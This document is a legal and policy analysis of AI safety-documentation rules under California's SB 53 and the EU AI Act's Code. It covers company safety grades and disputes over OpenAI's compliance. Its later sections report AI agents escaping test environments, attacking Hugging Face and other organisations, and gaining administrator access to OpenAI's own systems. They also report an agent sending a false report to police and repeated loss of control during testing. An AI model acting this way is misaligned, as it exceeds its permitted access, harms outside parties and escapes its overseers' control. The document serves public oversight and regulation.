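Anthropic's later models raised the harder question of whether safeguards could make a dangerous model acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for under $50 a run. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended under export-control rules, citing national security.

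Anthropic could not justify releasing Fable 5 with a low score, as it could for a weaker model, so it had to rely on the safeguards. Only the Code would require Anthropic to put that justification in writing. The federal government disagreed with Anthropic's decision, but it acted under a law unrelated to safety documents.

Meta's release of Muse Wonder in October came with much less evidence, at least at first. Constantin reported that Meta published no benchmarks to support its claim to match its rivals on coding, financial and legal work, and that its chief AI officer invited doubters to try the model. California's law does not require evidence for these commercial claims. But Meta offered the model to outside developers on the day of the announcement, which counts as deployment. If training the model took more than 10^26 operations, Meta had to publish a transparency report, including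 a summary of its risk assessments, by the same day.

Ziosi and colleagues found in their 2026 review that companies across the wider industry had adopted model cards and system cards unevenly.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the most detailed recent assessment in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. The assessment did not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

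Three of the areas relate to the documents that the new laws require. *Safety frameworks* covers a company's policy for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. *Risk assessment* covers the tests the company ran on its current flagship models. *Information sharing* covers what the company tells the public and governments.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
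|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | No | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | D- |

Signing the Code is a poor predictor of these grades. Meta refused to sign but did better in all three areas than xAI and Mistral, which signed at least the safety chapter. The three highest-graded companies all signed, but they had published safety policies before the Code's duties began to apply, so the Code cannot fully explain their grades.

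Anthropic and Meta received higher grades for their frameworks than for their testing, which suggests that their policies were somewhat ahead of their practice. The reverse was true of Google DeepMind. These gaps are small, and the experts could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, so a difference of one step may not mean much. The overall grades also depend on sharp cutoffs. OpenAI received a C for an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and xAI received an F for 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

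The index does not measure whether a company complies with the law. Its risk assessment indicators, for example, cover whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tried to draw them out, whether it ran trials with human participants, and how far outsiders took part. They do not cover whether the company argued convincingly that the remaining risk was acceptable, so a company could score well for thorough testing even if its tests did not support its conclusion.

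The experts also worked from public material and a company survey, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They had no access to confidential filings. Mistral's F for its framework therefore means that it had not published one, though the AI Office might have one.

Academic researchers have also assessed company policies. In the month the Code was published, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched existing company practices to the Code's safety measures. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them after the Seoul summit. Siméon Campos co-wrote both papers, and Henry Papadatos co-wrote the second. Both have also written in favour of the Code, so these assessments are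 not fully independent of the debate about it.

### What remains hidden

The public can see which companies have signed the Code, which have published frameworks, and what they chose to include in their system cards. The Commission's list of signatories does not show which models have a Model Report, whether the reports arrived on time, or whether officials found any of them inadequate.

The same is true of internal use in California. A large developer that follows the default schedule should have sent Cal OES about three summaries by early December 2026. These are confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company sent careful assessments or only a sentence each time. The public has so far seen little of the checking by public bodies that the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes.

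This secrecy makes it risky to draw conclusions from gaps in the published documents. OpenAI's public summary has no forecast of when its models will reach the next tier, but its full EU Framework may well contain one. By contrast, if a limit or safeguard is missing from the company's Californian framework and OpenAI has not marked a redaction, it has made no commitment on that point that California could enforce.

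Officials who can read the confidential documents may also miss things. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions of safety that are still partly the companies' own and are hard to compare. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, where they could see tests that a company left out of its report and ask the staff why they stopped testing when they did.

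## Disputes over compliance

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have found that a developer broke any of the new rules on safety documents. Four disputes have begun to test what those rules mean. Two are about whether OpenAI kept its written promises, and the other two are about AI agents that broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

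OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was also the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests: professional-level puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied its safeguards against malicious users.

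The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had left out a different set of safeguards, those against *misalignment*, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, and OpenAI had not yet published a separate one for California. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company's reported defence was about what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether the law made it binding.

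The disagreement comes down to one row of a table in that policy, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025.

| Column | Contents of the row for High cyber capability |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | More numerous and more automated cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, models that get past OpenAI's own controls could undermine its handling of every other risk. |
| Safeguard guidelines | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

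OpenAI reads the columns together and holds that the misalignment safeguards address a risk that arises only with long-range autonomy, so a model without that ability does not need them. The Midas Project relies on the wording of the safeguards column alone, which does not include that condition.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording alone. Another table in the policy also supports its position by calling for a "misalignment" safeguards report whenever a model reaches High in any main category. But that line appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", and the disputed safeguards appear under "guidelines". OpenAI could argue that text under either heading is not a firm commitment.

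The complaint also does not show that OpenAI used the model widely within the company. This matters because the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, not to selling the model. Wide internal use seems likely for a coding model at a software company, but the state would have to establish it.

Even on OpenAI's reading of the policy, the company needed good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The policy defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement, and accepted that it had no definitive test. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's own system card says that GPT-5.3-Codex makes coherent progress over long tasks.

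OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to one model. It assumed the model had a dangerous level of hacking skill because it could not rule this out, but it did not assume autonomy, because indirect tests had not demonstrated it. There may be a good reason for the difference, but in an EU Model Report OpenAI would have to give that reason and allow a safety margin for the weakness of the tests.

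OpenAI called the wording of its policy "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" and noted that OpenAI had not updated its plan before the release. The law requires a developer to publish a justification for a material change to its framework, but not for a clarification. A company could therefore avoid this duty by explaining its wording after the fact in a document about a new model.

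The argument would not have arisen if the policy had included the sentence "We require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy." Critics would also have asked much earlier how OpenAI measures autonomy.

California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation. If the state sued, a court would first have to choose between the two readings, and the ambiguity would help OpenAI. Having acted in good faith would help it less, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow a framework.

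### The missing risk tiers

In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported on 14 September that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The latest accusation was that OpenAI had not published the assessments it promised in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and to assigning it a risk tier from one to three for each. OpenAI's document, however, sets out no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers or has a section that matches any of the four risks. OpenAI instead reported results under its Preparedness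 Framework, and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

The gap is hardest to defend for loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI did not assess the models for this risk, it failed to follow its framework, and if it did assess them, it had to summarise the assessment and the result in each model's transparency report.

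OpenAI responds that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. On this reading, the assessments exist under other names. The table compares these names, using the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

| Risk in the framework for California | Nearest equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
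|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity, with High and Critical levels |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical capabilities, with the same two levels; nuclear and radiological threats as a research topic without levels |
| Loss of control | No single category. AI self-improvement has levels; autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards are research topics without them |
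| Harmful manipulation | None |

The answer is reasonable for cyber offence, since a reader who knows that Astra is rated Critical has roughly the information a tier would give. It is weak for loss of control, because the self-improvement category measures how much a model speeds up AI research. A model could speed up research a great deal and still be easy to control, or speed it up very little and be hard to control. SB 53 requires no summary for manipulation, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves manipulation out, so that part of the complaint rests only on OpenAI's promise to follow its framework.

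This defence could also weaken OpenAI's position, because the more the company relies on the voluntary Preparedness Framework to show compliance, the more easily the state can argue that the promises in it are legally binding too. For example, in the April 2025 version, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development of any model at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The state could ask whether OpenAI had done so for Astra.

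Anyone can check this complaint by searching a system card for a tier, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint depends on how to read a table and on facts internal to the company. The check is possible because OpenAI named specific risks and levels, so here too a more precise promise created more legal risk.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. The state does not appear to have announced an SB 53 case over either of the Midas Project's complaints.

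### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into three organisations.

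SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly, though many people would use the term for the attack on Hugging Face. The table applies the four parts of the definition to that attack.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, resulting in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
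| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near the law's threshold |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is reported to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

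Pho noted that the state took the position that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The facts directly support this for the threshold's first three parts, but the fourth is less clear. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not necessarily a test of whether models will deceive the company running it. An attack by hundreds of agents that OpenAI did not stop could also suggest a higher catastrophic risk. However, the word "deceives" may not cover the attack, because an agent that escapes through a software flaw has defeated a control but has not necessarily misled anyone. An agent that disguised its activity in the logs would fit the definition much better.

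The requirement of death or injury is the main defect, because a developer can lose control of a model completely and not have to report it to the state as long as nobody is hurt. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Conceivably, none of those events was reportable. The EU's Code, by contrast, takes near misses into account, which can disprove a safety argument as thoroughly as accidents can.

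SB 53's other documents would have revealed little about an unreleased model so soon after the attack. OpenAI made the attack public itself.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to do so. Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also proposed stronger cybersecurity protection throughout development, to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls.

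OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" improves on SB 53 because it covers attempts and does not require injury, but the rest of the definition is narrow.

The table shows how both definitions apply to further incidents. The incident involving OpenAI's own systems comes from the state's complaint. The others come from Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four non-profits filed in November.

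| Alleged incident | Critical safety incident now? | Serious incident under OpenAI's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to hack a university's digital library | Probably not | Yes, if the attempt could have exposed confidential data |
| An agent enters an Australian government healthcare database | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | No, because it bypassed no security controls |
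| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems | Only if they used deception and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, because no third party was involved |

The last row is the most troubling because agents that control a developer's own systems might be able to switch off its monitoring or copy a model's weights, which would be a step towards a much larger loss of control. OpenAI's proposed security duties would apply to such a case, but its definition would not require the developer to look for one or report it. A better definition would include any escape from a test environment and any unauthorised access, regardless of who owns the system.

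OpenAI's position had changed considerably in a year. In August 2025, it had encouraged California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). Had California agreed, OpenAI's signature on the Code might have satisfied its duties in the state. What those duties are during testing would then have been a question for the EU, where lawyers disagree about the answer.

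### California's lawsuit and the use of company statements

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to end a condition that harms the public at large. Neither law depends on whether a critical safety incident took place.

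The opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. A breach of it could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because a practice can count as "unlawful" under that law if it violates another statute. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would be an obvious basis for such a claim.

In those paragraphs, the attorney general makes three uses of what OpenAI had written or said:

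- **Warnings as proof of knowledge.** OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta argues that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".
- **Assurances as deception.** OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading, since OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face.
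- **Internal policies as a standard of conduct.** Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow them.

The claim about internal policies resembles SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but it could be broader. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can also use unpublished rules as evidence that the company knew what care was needed and did not take it.

OpenAI described the events differently when it disclosed the attack, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident", which suggests that the company could not easily have foreseen it. Both descriptions could be partly true. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents attack another company in this way, but a company that removes safeguards from models with strong hacking skills has reason to expect them to test the limits of their containment. Whether OpenAI's monitoring was strong enough is a separate question, and the delay is hard to explain.

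Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a non-profit accused OpenAI in another lawsuit of violating California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, the state had to sue partly because it could not find out what had happened.

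Deception seems easier to prove than public nuisance. A court can compare the claim of "constant oversight" with the days that passed before OpenAI noticed. To prove a public nuisance, the state has to persuade the court that a company's testing programme is a continuing danger to everyone with a connected computer, which is a less familiar kind of case.

Vague language therefore has opposite effects in these disputes. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, an unclear promise made it harder to show that OpenAI had broken it, whereas in Bonta's suit, broad reassurance gives the state a claim to challenge. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, tells customers that it tests its models "securely". A single escape would make that look false. If Larkfield had instead written that staff review the activity logs once a day, the statement would still be true after an escape as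 long as staff had done those reviews, and readers could judge whether once a day was enough.

Developers' warnings about AI can also be used against them in court. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and much of the evidence in the suit's opening pages consists of the companies' own predictions of disaster. The plaintiffs quote a filing for investors in which Anthropic wrote that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. They seek an injunction, arguing that the companies know the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

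Such lawsuits could lead companies to keep quiet about risk, which would defeat the purpose of a disclosure law. This effect is limited because securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments. A company that could show a court a specific danger, the safeguard it chose and why it thought the safeguard sufficient would also be in a much stronger position than one that had only described the danger. A safety case contains all three, so the threat of litigation may give American developers a reason to write one even though no American statute does.

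### Whether the EU can act on escapes during testing

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

The companies gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

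The main legal obstacle is that the Act, according to MLex (2026), does not apply to "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts as such testing.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who reads the Act narrowly. In the quotations that Bot Mutiny reproduces, he argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, that its drafters never imagined such escapes, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent breaks out.

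An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should regulate the tests, but it does not show that the Act regulates them. A law could regulate only the sale of vaccines, and it would not cover a leak from a vaccine laboratory. The Commission has better arguments in the text of the Act. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents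 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and this wording gives that theory some support.

The theory works best for a model that is already on the market. According to Faegre Drinker, the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If the tested version counts as the same model as one already on the EU market, the exemption for models not yet on the market might not cover it. Scannell's reading may well be right, however, about the unreleased model.

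The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for events in July would be retroactive. The Commission could respond by focusing on what the company did afterwards, such as whether it corrected its risk assessment or went on testing in the same way.

If the narrow reading prevails, a company could run a model for months before its release, with its safeguards removed, without having to meet any of the EU's strongest requirements. According to the Euronews report, independent experts who advise the AI Office told Virkkunen that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security. There is also concern that many incidents go unreported. Some lawmakers and legal experts are already asking whether the Act needs an amendment. A modest one could keep ordinary research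 exempt and apply the security and incident-reporting duties to any model above the computing threshold as soon as a company begins to test it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies, and that neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions. To fine either company over the escapes, the Commission will have to show that the Act applied to the tests.
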